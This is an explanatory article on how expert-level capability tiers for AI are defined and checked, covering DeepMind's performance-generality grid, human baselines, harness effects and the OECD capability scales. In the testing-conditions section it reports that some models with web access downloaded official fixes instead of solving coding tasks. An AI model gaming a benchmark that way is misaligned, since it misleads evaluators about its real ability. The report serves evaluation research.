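# Expert-level capability tiers for AI systems: how grades are set, which tasks break them and how to check them

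## What a capability level claims

A capability level, or tier, is a named step on a scale of what an AI system can do. Most of these scales compare systems with people, rising from the level of an unskilled person at some kind of work to that of a professional and then an expert. A much-cited scale comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "expert" for systems at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, meaning they outperform about nine in ten people who have the skill.

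Comparing AI systems with people is popular because nearly everyone has some idea of what a competent lawyer or programmer can do, whereas a score of 80% means little to anyone who has not seen the questions. But a grade such as "expert in biology" leaves much unstated. To award it, somebody has to settle the domain, the tasks that represent it, the people who set the standard, the score that counts as good enough, and the test conditions.

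"Biology" could mean recalling facts about cells, designing an experiment or keeping a cell culture alive, so a grader who tests only recall has graded something narrower than the word suggests. The grader can test only a sample of the domain, such as 200 multiple-choice questions or ten laboratory protocols with planted mistakes. The comparison group might be undergraduates, working biologists, or virologists answering questions about viruses. The cut-off might be the group's average or the start of its top tenth. The conditions include the time limit, the number of attempts and access to search engines or reference books, and they may differ between the system and the people. Two honest graders can make different choices and give the same system opposite grades.

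The phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions of access and effort. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that these unstated choices largely determine whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The paper takes one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definition with evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills or on psychological tests of ability. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than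 a finding.

### Tasks and people

People usually grade AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks that each require a repair to an existing software project, and automated tests check whether the repair works.

A benchmark score indicates a capability level only when compared with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) cites a baseline for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Specialists in the relevant fields average about 70%, and the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88%.

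The description of the group matters as much as the number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, requires developers who include a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. A developer that calls the group "experts" must also name their fields. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, gives this kind of detail about its baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to the tasks, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, had at least two people attempt every task, and took the best attempt as the expert score. The best attempt is a higher standard than the average one, so a system could fall short of this baseline and still beat the typical recruit.

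Other papers compare AI systems with far wider groups. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, while Romero and colleagues try to estimate how the world's population would perform. Headlines can describe matching any of these groups as "human level".

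### One score, several grades

A hypothetical coding test shows how much these choices matter. Of its 100 tasks, 70 are short, self-contained functions and 30 are repairs inside a large, unfamiliar program. A system scores 80%, while ordinary programmers average 55% and specialists average 85%.

Suppose that "expert" means at or above the 90th percentile of the comparison group. A percentile depends on the spread of scores as well as the average. Suppose also that scores in both groups follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 15 points among ordinary programmers and 6 among specialists. The system scores 25 points above the ordinary programmers' average, or 25/15 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations, which puts it at about the 95th percentile and makes it an expert. It scores 5 points below the specialists' average, or 5/6 ≈ 0.83 standard deviations,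 which puts it at about the 20th percentile, well short of expert. It would count as an expert in this comparison too if the grader changed the cut-off to "within five points of the specialists' average".

Something similar happened with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI announced that it had scored in about the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, could find no documentation for the figure. A chart for the February sitting in Illinois did put the score near the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July. A chart for the July sitting put the same score at about the 68th percentile. Martínez then used much the same bell-curve arithmetic as above to estimate that the score was at about the 62nd percentile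 among first-time candidates. Among only those who passed, and so could become lawyers, it was at about the 48th.

The mix of tasks can do as much as the choice of people. In the invented test, suppose the system's 80% consists of 95% on the short functions and 45% on the repairs. Specialists get 88% and 78%, ordinary programmers 64% and 34%. Those figures reproduce the averages given above, and they also yield the averages for any other mix:

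| Short functions / repairs | System | Ordinary programmers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 90% | 61% | 87% |
| 70 / 30 | 80% | 55% | 85% |
| 30 / 70 | 60% | 43% | 81% |

With 90 short functions in the test, the system beats the average specialist, and with 30 it trails by 21 points. The system and the specialist tie when short functions make up 82.5% of the tasks. Neither version involves cheating, and the word "coding" doesn't specify which mix better represents the domain. A company that maintains old software would have reason to prefer the bottom row. Scores on the bar exam also depend on the mix of tasks. Half of its marks come from essays, on which Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 15th percentile of those who passed, far below its overall percentile.

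### Testing conditions

Conditions are the easiest of the five choices to overlook, because few people outside the field know that a language model is rarely tested alone. It runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. One coding harness may give the model only a command line, while another adds tools for searching and editing files and condenses the record of past steps when it grows too long. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with gains from its tools to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use, provided that the human participants get the same tools.

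Researchers disagree about how much the harness changes a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also ran the same model in the same harness a second time, a control that most such comparisons lack. Across seven models and three harnesses, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as running the test again. Where they had enough tasks to put an upper limit on the difference, that limit was mostly 2 to 5 points, though some pairings of model and harness differed by 8 to 14. The control makes their study the better guide to an ordinary swap, but even 5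 points would bring the invented system level with the average specialist.

Access to information can matter more than any of this. In Liu and Han's early runs, the systems had web access, and in 71% of the trials with models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, they downloaded the official repair from the site where the project's developers had posted it. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection. Scores from the discarded runs would have overstated the systems' skill at repairing software.

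### Three uses of a level

People want capability levels for different purposes, and a grade that suits one purpose may mislead when used for another. Morris and colleagues connect AGI with goals, predictions and risks, which in practice means describing progress, planning for effects on work and deciding when a system needs safety measures.

To describe progress, researchers need a yardstick that stays fixed and still separates one system from the next. Human performance is useful for this because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes, it changes less than the record of the latest AI system. Benchmarks are less durable. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If five systems get between 94 and 96 questions right out of 100, for example, their order could be due to luck. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested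 60 language benchmarks by checking whether the gap between the first and fifth systems exceeded the expected noise, and found saturation in 29 of them. They distinguish saturation from reaching human level. A benchmark can still rank the leading systems well when all of them beat the human baseline.

Planning for AI's effects on work requires tests that resemble the job and a comparison with the people who now do it. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the term as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. Even if a system met that definition, its effects on wages and employment would, according to METR, also depend on how fast firms adopt it and on regulatory barriers. Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system could do so that legal and social obstacles do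 not affect the grade, which means an employer has to account for those obstacles separately. Burnell and colleagues add that tests of mental abilities cannot replace trials on the actual workflow.

In safety policy, a capability level can be the point at which a developer adds safeguards. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, expert performance is a common marker for chemical and biological skills. A developer who underrates a system may release a dangerous capability without protection, while an employer's concern is overrating a system and getting bad work. Safety testers therefore care about elicitation, the effort to get a system's best performance in a test, and may reasonably set a lower cut-off than an employer would for the same skill.

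It also matters who sets the cut-off. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI determines when someone can announce its arrival, which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. A firm that profits from a particular verdict may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check the criterion.

### Strong grades beside weak ones

A high grade is weaker evidence of untested abilities for an AI system than for a person, yet all three uses can lead people to read a grade that way. Someone who wins medals in mathematics can almost certainly read a clock, but AI systems don't follow this pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1%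 right, compared with 90.1% for people.

A capability profile, the set of a system's grades across domains, shows such gaps. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated profiles for several systems on eight abilities. Language and general knowledge were among the strongest, while planning actions and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. Better systems scored higher overall, but the order of strengths and weaknesses was largely the same across systems. Researchers often call an uneven profile "jagged".

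Some abilities barely show up in a profile because ordinary benchmarks test them poorly. One is few-shot learning, which means picking up a new task from a handful of examples or a short period of trial, as when a new clerk sees three invoices filed under a firm's unusual rules and files the fourth correctly. A fixed benchmark is a poor test of this because its tasks do not stay new for long. Open-ended tasks are also hard to benchmark because they have no fixed solution, no complete rules and slow or noisy feedback. Morris and colleagues discuss one from the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, which tests whether a system given $100,000 and several months can make $1 million.

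*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) accepts that new models may soon fix any particular lapse. Its larger concern is that human intuitions about how ability carries over from one task to another are badly wrong for AI. An interviewer who hears a candidate explain a difficult proof can safely assume a good deal about what else the candidate can do, but someone who reads that an AI system is an expert in mathematics or coding cannot assume that it is even adequate at handling objects, learning an unfamiliar game or running a shop. It is unclear why abilities that occur together in people don't do so in these systems, and how well, if at all, a high grade in one domain predicts performance in another.

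## The grid of performance and generality

The 90th-percentile cut-off for "expert" defines one row of a larger grid. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the breadth of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The grid crosses six levels of performance with two categories of generality, and the paper names example systems for every cell its authors consider occupied.

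| Level | Narrow: one clearly defined task or set of tasks | General: many kinds of non-physical task, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software, compilers | People working through a computer interface, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
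| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant; Jigsaw's detector of abusive comments; PaLI, which answers questions about images; IBM's Watson; leading language models on some tasks | None |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
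| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | None; such a system would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

The authors call these placings approximate because no standard test exists to settle them. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their September 2025 revision still listed no general system above Emerging.

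An Emerging system only has to match an unskilled person, but from Competent upwards the comparison is with adults who have the skill. A grader at those levels would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

Rival definitions of AGI fit on the same grid. Most earlier uses of the term correspond to Competent AGI. OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, comes closer to Exceptional AGI. When the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models were already AGI, they were describing what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI exists may only disagree about which row to call AGI.

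### Six principles

Before drawing up the grid, the authors compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and took six principles from them:

1. Grade what a system can do and ignore how it does it. This removes consciousness from the question, along with any requirement that the system work like a brain.
2. Require both breadth and quality. A model that will attempt any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong isn't yet general enough.
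3. Cover cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones, and metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking. Learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help are examples.
4. Grade potential, whether or not anyone puts the system to use.
5. Choose test tasks that resemble things people value in real life, even when they are harder to score than a quiz. Psychologists call this ecological validity.
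6. Describe a path with several stages instead of a single finish line. The authors' model is the scale of driving automation, from level 0 to level 5, that engineers use for self-driving cars.

Grading a system's potential can conflict with testing it realistically. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert but adds that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it too hard to write the prompts that bring out its best work. A grader measuring potential would record the higher grade, while one testing ordinary use would record the lower.

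### Autonomy as a separate scale

How capable a system is and how much it does on its own are different questions, so the authors give autonomy its own scale:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely to work well with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
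| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training at chess against a program that analyses the games | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
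| 5. Agent | The AI works alone | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

"Expert" means the top tenth of skilled adults on the performance scale, but on the autonomy scale it describes a working relationship in which the AI takes the lead.

A higher capability level makes more of these relationships possible, but people still choose among them. A school might keep AI out of an exam however good the AI is. Risk depends on both the relationship and the capability level. Morris and colleagues associate the tool role with loss of human skill and the agent role with misalignment (a system pursuing goals its users don't share) and concentration of power. They also expect Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes than lower levels but displace more workers.

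### What the general column leaves out and requires

The general column covers only non-physical tasks because, according to Morris and colleagues, physical abilities seemed to be lagging behind the rest. They also allow that a system may need experience of the physical world to succeed at some cognitive tasks. Still, a system that cannot pick up a cup could be graded Expert AGI. It would fail one of the five tests of AGI that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed, which is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

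Physical skill can still earn a narrow grade. The authors say that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI. A robot that cooks, cleans and repairs furniture is harder to place, because it does too many things to be narrow in the ordinary sense, but none of them counts towards a general grade.

The column also requires that the tasks include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues argue that this ability is a key prerequisite for generality because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. On that reasoning, a system that is poor at few-shot learning should not get a high general grade, however well it writes or codes.

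Their discussion of testing leaves open whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones, to count as general. It also sets no limit on how much practice a system may have. A system that needs 10,000 attempts to learn a card game has learned a new skill, but a person who needed that many would seem a very slow learner.

### Which tasks make up "most"

A system earns a general level by reaching it on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues speak of passing the majority of a benchmark, but elsewhere they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and call the exact figure an open research question. A majority could be 51%, while a very high share suggests something nearer 90%.

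A system's grade can depend on what "most" means. Suppose a grader lists 20 non-physical tasks. The system is Expert at 12 written tasks, such as fixing a bug, proving a theorem or summarising a contract. It is Competent at four planning and negotiation tasks, and only Emerging at four that test learning from a few examples. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means three-quarters, the system is a Competent AGI, because it is at least Competent at 16 of the 20. If it means nine-tenths, the system is an Emerging AGI, in the same cell as the ChatGPT of 2023.

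Suppose the system stays the same and the list changes. A second grader replaces the four learning tasks with four more kinds of written work, at which the system is also Expert. A third grader thinks that fixing a bug and writing a short program are both just coding, and merges the twelve written tasks into six on similar grounds. The third grader then fills the six free places with four learning tasks, at which the system is Emerging, and two planning tasks, at which it is Competent.

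| Task list | Expert or better | Competent or better | Grade if "most" is over half | Grade if three-quarters | Grade if nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Expert | Competent | Emerging |
| More written work | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Expert | Expert | Competent |
| More learning and planning | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 | Competent | Emerging | Emerging |

The nine combinations produce each of the three grades three times. Morris and colleagues could reject the list with more written work because it has no test of learning. They would find it harder to choose between the other two lists, because they give no rule for whether fixing a bug and writing a program are one task or two.

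They could make the learning tasks compulsory. Both remaining lists would then lead to a grade of Emerging under every meaning of "most", so how a grader divides up written work would no longer matter. But a few learning tests would decide the whole grade, and a flaw in them could lower a system's grade by two levels.

Aguilera Briones suggests that whoever sets the definition should fix its domains before seeing a system's results and declare any later change. That would stop a developer from shaping the list of domains around its own product. It wouldn't help anyone choose between two lists that different graders had written in good faith.

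### Objections and replies

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, whereas the grid has only two columns. They argue that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is, and they propose five degrees above zero:

1. One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is their example.
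2. A closely related set of tasks. They put Waymo's self-driving car here, because driving is a bundle of connected tasks.
3. Several domains that call on different mental abilities. They place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
4. The majority of human cognitive domains.
5. All human cognitive tasks in every domain.

AlphaGo and the Waymo car would both be narrow on the older grid, but these degrees distinguish them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reuses the grid but describes current systems as hard to assign to a stage. It proposes a "specialized generalist", which also falls between the narrow and general columns, as a route from Emerging to Expert AGI.

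Morris and colleagues could fairly reply that they define generality as a range of tasks, which is already a matter of degree, and that only their table reduces it to two columns. A grader could report that a system is Expert on 12 tasks out of 20. The five degrees have problems too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach no percentile to words such as "mastery", so a system's breadth depends on an unstated standard of performance. Their fourth degree also requires counting domains, which raises the same problem as "most".

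The lack of an agreed set of tests is a more serious objection, which Morris and colleagues raise themselves. They decline to propose a benchmark because the work is complex and needs many points of view, but they describe a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They argue that if a system kept passing the new tasks, any undiscovered failures would be too odd or specialised to matter in practice. This is a sensible standard, but it can't be applied until someone builds the benchmark.

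Until then, graders have to rely on judgement. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd applied the levels to the models of early 2026 and graded them Emerging, not Competent. He judged them expert at coding tasks lasting several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers, but worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people trying to cheat them and learning from long experience. He grants that the threshold for counting as general is arbitrary. Someone who listed more coding tasks and fewer long projects could have defended a higher grade for the same models.

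Showing that a system is not an AGI at some level is also easier than showing that it is. According to Morris and colleagues, a critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. A supporter has to show success across the whole benchmark, and that benchmark doesn't exist.

The comparison group is also open to dispute. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds culture and upbringing to the reasons "human-level" has no fixed meaning. "Skilled adults" is better than "humans", but it sets very different standards in different fields. Hundreds of millions of people can write English, so the top tenth includes many who don't write for a living, and a system graded Expert at English could be worse than a working editor. Nearly everyone who can do brain surgery is a trained surgeon, so a system graded Competent at it would match a typical professional.

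Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own comparison group. They justify DALL-E 2's Expert grade by saying that its images are better than most people could draw, although their rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It expresses a model's scores as distances from a human average. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5), or 1.99 standard deviations above. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against an average of 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8 points), or 1.02 below. Its figures are only illustrative, but the paper describes the people in the mathematics comparison as experts and those in the visual one simply as humans. Against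 ordinary adults, the model's lead in mathematics would presumably be much larger.

There is also no procedure for revising the levels. Aguilera Briones would ask whether changes to a definition are recorded, whether older results can still be interpreted, and who has the authority to make the changes. Morris and colleagues want the list of tasks to grow and call for a way of agreeing on additions, but they don't set one up or name anyone to run it. Their one change of label, from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", left the cut-off at the 99th percentile, so anyone can translate the old grades. A change of tasks is harder to undo. In the invented example, replacing four tasks could raise the system from Competent to Expert. Benchmarks saturate, so keeping the tasks fixed isn't a good answer. It would help to put a version number on each grade and to retest older systems whenever the list changes.

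### What Google DeepMind kept and changed in 2026

Google DeepMind's own researchers have not settled on the grid. Burnell and colleagues call it a first step and compare systems with a broad sample of adults instead of skilled adults. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) covers how AI might develop after reaching human level and uses the grid mainly as a reference point. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, two of the grid's original authors, also worked on that report.

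The report's definition of AGI keeps the comparison with people, the concern with both breadth and quality, and the focus on cognitive tasks. It uses "AGI" to mean a system at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks and treats this as the same thing as Competent AGI. But Competent AGI is quite different, because it requires a system to match the median of people who have the skill. The median adult can't write a computer program or read an X-ray, so a system could match that adult with very little ability at either. A reader who takes the two definitions as equivalent will think the report sets a higher bar for AGI than it does.

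In the 2023 grid, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms every individual person across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring it to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks that matter to people. They have in mind tens of thousands of experts spending ten years on a single problem, and they expect an ASI to do the same work at least ten times faster. They limit the human group to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a limit they could match any machine by building a superintelligence and using its answers.

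They also considered defining an ASI as a system whose results no longer improve when a large group of people is added. They rejected this definition, partly because it might set the bar much higher and partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though people would still have to turn the system's work into something they find useful.

Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum instead of distinct levels. They explain it with the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages a system's performance over every task a computer could pose, giving more weight to simpler tasks. In principle, this removes the need to choose 20 tasks. The authors say they don't intend the test literally, and nobody can run it, so graders still have to choose a list in practice.

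Genewein and colleagues drop the Expert and Exceptional rows. A system that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall somewhere between what they call AGI and ASI. They say it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, although the 2023 grid puts it two rows below that. They draw no finer distinctions because their report doesn't need them, but an employer deciding whether to trust a system with skilled work would need them.

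## Scales built from human abilities

The grid of performance and generality has no agreed list of tasks, so two careful graders can rate the same system differently. Psychologists have spent more than a century dividing human ability into parts and writing tests for each, and some graders now start from those parts. These graders give separate grades for language, memory, vision and so on, then consider whether the grades can be combined into a meaningful whole.

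### The OECD's nine scales

In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released its AI Capability Indicators to tell governments what AI can do without making them interpret benchmark scores. The OECD is an intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The indicators took five years to develop, and the OECD still describes them as a beta version. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters, and another 25 reviewed them.

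The nine scales have five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do with the ability. The domains come from human psychology, but the steps between levels are based on what is difficult for AI systems, which may not be difficult for people.

To assign a grade, the experts look for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the evidence they would have liked, which is formal tests with comparable results for people and machines. For many abilities nobody has written such tests. The experts fell back on competitions, case studies of individual systems and their own judgement, so the grades rest on very uneven foundations:

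| Scale | Level given | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 3 | Benchmarks for about half of the field's 40 or so types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Case studies of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 for formal planning programs; language models mix levels 1 and 3 | Five to ten benchmarks per level, plus human tests that researchers could adapt |
| Creativity | 3 | Examples of systems and their output |
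| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Three benchmarks for language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are built |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and ratings of 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks, all at the lower levels |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

The vision scale has some of the best evidence. The experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and placed each on the scale. Half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. Separately, they rated 32 component abilities, such as detecting motion, by combining their own reading of the research with a survey of computer scientists and, unusually, the answers of ChatGPT 4o. Both exercises suggested that level 3 was the highest level at which performance was robust.

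The experts set the grade for knowledge, learning and memory by examining how systems work and what kinds of information they can store, retrieve and learn, rather than by using test scores. A grader who knows that a model stops learning when its training ends can put it at level 3 without giving it any tasks.

The level descriptions for these two very different abilities show what a grade covers:

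| Level | Manipulation | Knowledge, learning and memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up and places rigid, easily gripped objects in a tidy setting. Example: "moving boxes of cereal in a warehouse from pre-taught locations" | Stores and retrieves "structured information" such as tables and rules. Example: financial accounting |
| 2 | Copes with some clutter and varied shapes, but "elastic or slippery materials remain challenging". Example: putting toy blocks in a container | Searches "loosely organised information". Example: planning a trip |
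| 3 | Selects objects "amid distractions" and handles reflective or low-friction surfaces. Example: setting a table | Extracts meaning from huge datasets and applies it to new situations, but lacks "real-time learning capabilities". Example: computer programming |
| 4 | Works around heavy clutter and hidden objects, but slower than a person. Example: unloading a dishwasher | Learns "incrementally through interaction with the world and other agents". Example: supporting the elderly |
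| 5 | Works anywhere, with skill "equivalent to a skilled human under strict time constraints". Example: helping someone dress | Combines many kinds of knowledge and memory with "human-like cognitive flexibility". Example: scientific research |

The manipulation levels describe increasingly difficult handling, most of which a tester could check with a robot in a kitchen. The knowledge levels instead describe increasingly sophisticated kinds of learning, illustrated by tasks that a system may be able to do without that learning. For example, a system that does useful scientific research but forgets each project when the session ends performs a level 5 task without the continuing learning that defines level 4. Since a grade requires all aspects of an ability up to that level, the system stays at level 3, alongside programs that write stories and summarise documents.

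Some of the illustrations also seem to be in the wrong order, with easier tasks at higher levels. On the metacognition scale, the level 1 example is a robot deciding whether it can cook a Vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and how long that will take. The level 5 example is an assistant finding a file whose name refers to an eclipse and emailing it to someone called Jason.

The same number also means different things on different scales. Level 5 corresponds to a skilled person in manipulation, ordinary human sight in vision and a world-class creator in creativity. The OECD acknowledges that its scales vary in whether they refer to average or expert people, and it wants to fix this. Until it does, nobody can convert level 5 into the "Expert" row of Morris and colleagues' grid.

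The scales also overlap. The higher levels of the language, vision, social interaction and robotic intelligence scales require continuous learning, as do those of the knowledge, learning and memory scale. A system that cannot learn continuously therefore loses marks on several scales for one weakness. That may be a fair measure of how much the weakness matters, but five low grades are not evidence of five separate weaknesses.

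### A grade for AI in general

An OECD grade describes the state of the art in a field, not any one product. For example, the experts put both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT remembers conversations well but has no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. No system has all the strengths of both.

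The grades on the nine scales may also come from different systems. The vision grade may come from a driving system and the manipulation grade from a factory arm. The OECD warns that abilities shown in narrow applications may be hard to combine in one general system. Its nine grades together describe the whole field, and a reader who takes them to describe a single machine will overestimate that machine.

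The grades are also old. The OECD settled them in November 2024, using systems such as GPT-4 as examples, and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. In mid-2026 the project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, had a new measure for occupations but no revised ratings, so the levels in the table are best read as a record of 2024. The descriptions stay useful longer than the ratings, because unloading a dishwasher is the same task whatever the latest robot can do.

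### From scales to occupations

The OECD designed the scales partly to compare AI with the demands of jobs. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out the method in 2025. The method uses O*NET, an American database that describes about 900 occupations and their tasks. Graders read a job's description, decide what level the job needs on each scale, and subtract the level AI has reached.

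One of the OECD's examples is adapting lessons to students' different needs and interests, a task that O*NET lists for teachers. The OECD tentatively judged that this needs level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI is at level 3 in language, level 2 in social interaction and level 2 in problem solving, so it falls short by three levels in social interaction and by two in each of the others.

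The OECD (2026) applied the approach widely in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which reports an AI Capability Gap index for each occupation. A low figure means that AI is close to the abilities the job requires. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026), the main groups scored as follows:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
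| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers scored at or near zero. The OECD calls this exposure. It does not forecast that the jobs will disappear, because that also depends on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

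The figure for food preparation is harder to interpret. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* refers to a "total gap index". If the total is the sum of the missing levels, a kitchen job that includes unloading a dishwasher, a level 4 task, would have a gap of 2 in manipulation alone. That would leave only 0.5 for the other eight scales. A job can therefore have a low total even if AI cannot do it because it lacks a single ability. The gap on each scale is more useful to an employer than the total.

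InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computer and mathematical jobs, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If the measure starts from the 2024 ratings, part of that rise may have happened since then.

### Human intelligence in ten parts

The OECD's experts drew on psychology in general, but *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues published in October 2025, takes its domains from one theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC). CHC describes human intelligence as a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as scanning a picture for a detail below those.

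The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after three psychologists. Raymond Cattell separated the ability to reason about new problems from accumulated knowledge, his student John Horn extended the list of abilities, and John Carroll re-analysed hundreds of sets of test scores in a 1993 book. All three used factor analysis, a method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across a group of people.

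Suppose 1,000 people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation of shapes, and predicting how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.72, where 1 means the scores rise in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. The two spatial tests correlate at 0.56, but each verbal test correlates at only about 0.3 with each spatial test.

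A simple explanation may be that the four tests measure two underlying abilities. Factor analysis gives each test a loading, a number for how strongly it reflects an ability. If vocabulary and general knowledge have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on verbal ability, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the two spatial tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on spatial ability, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Both predictions match the observed correlations.

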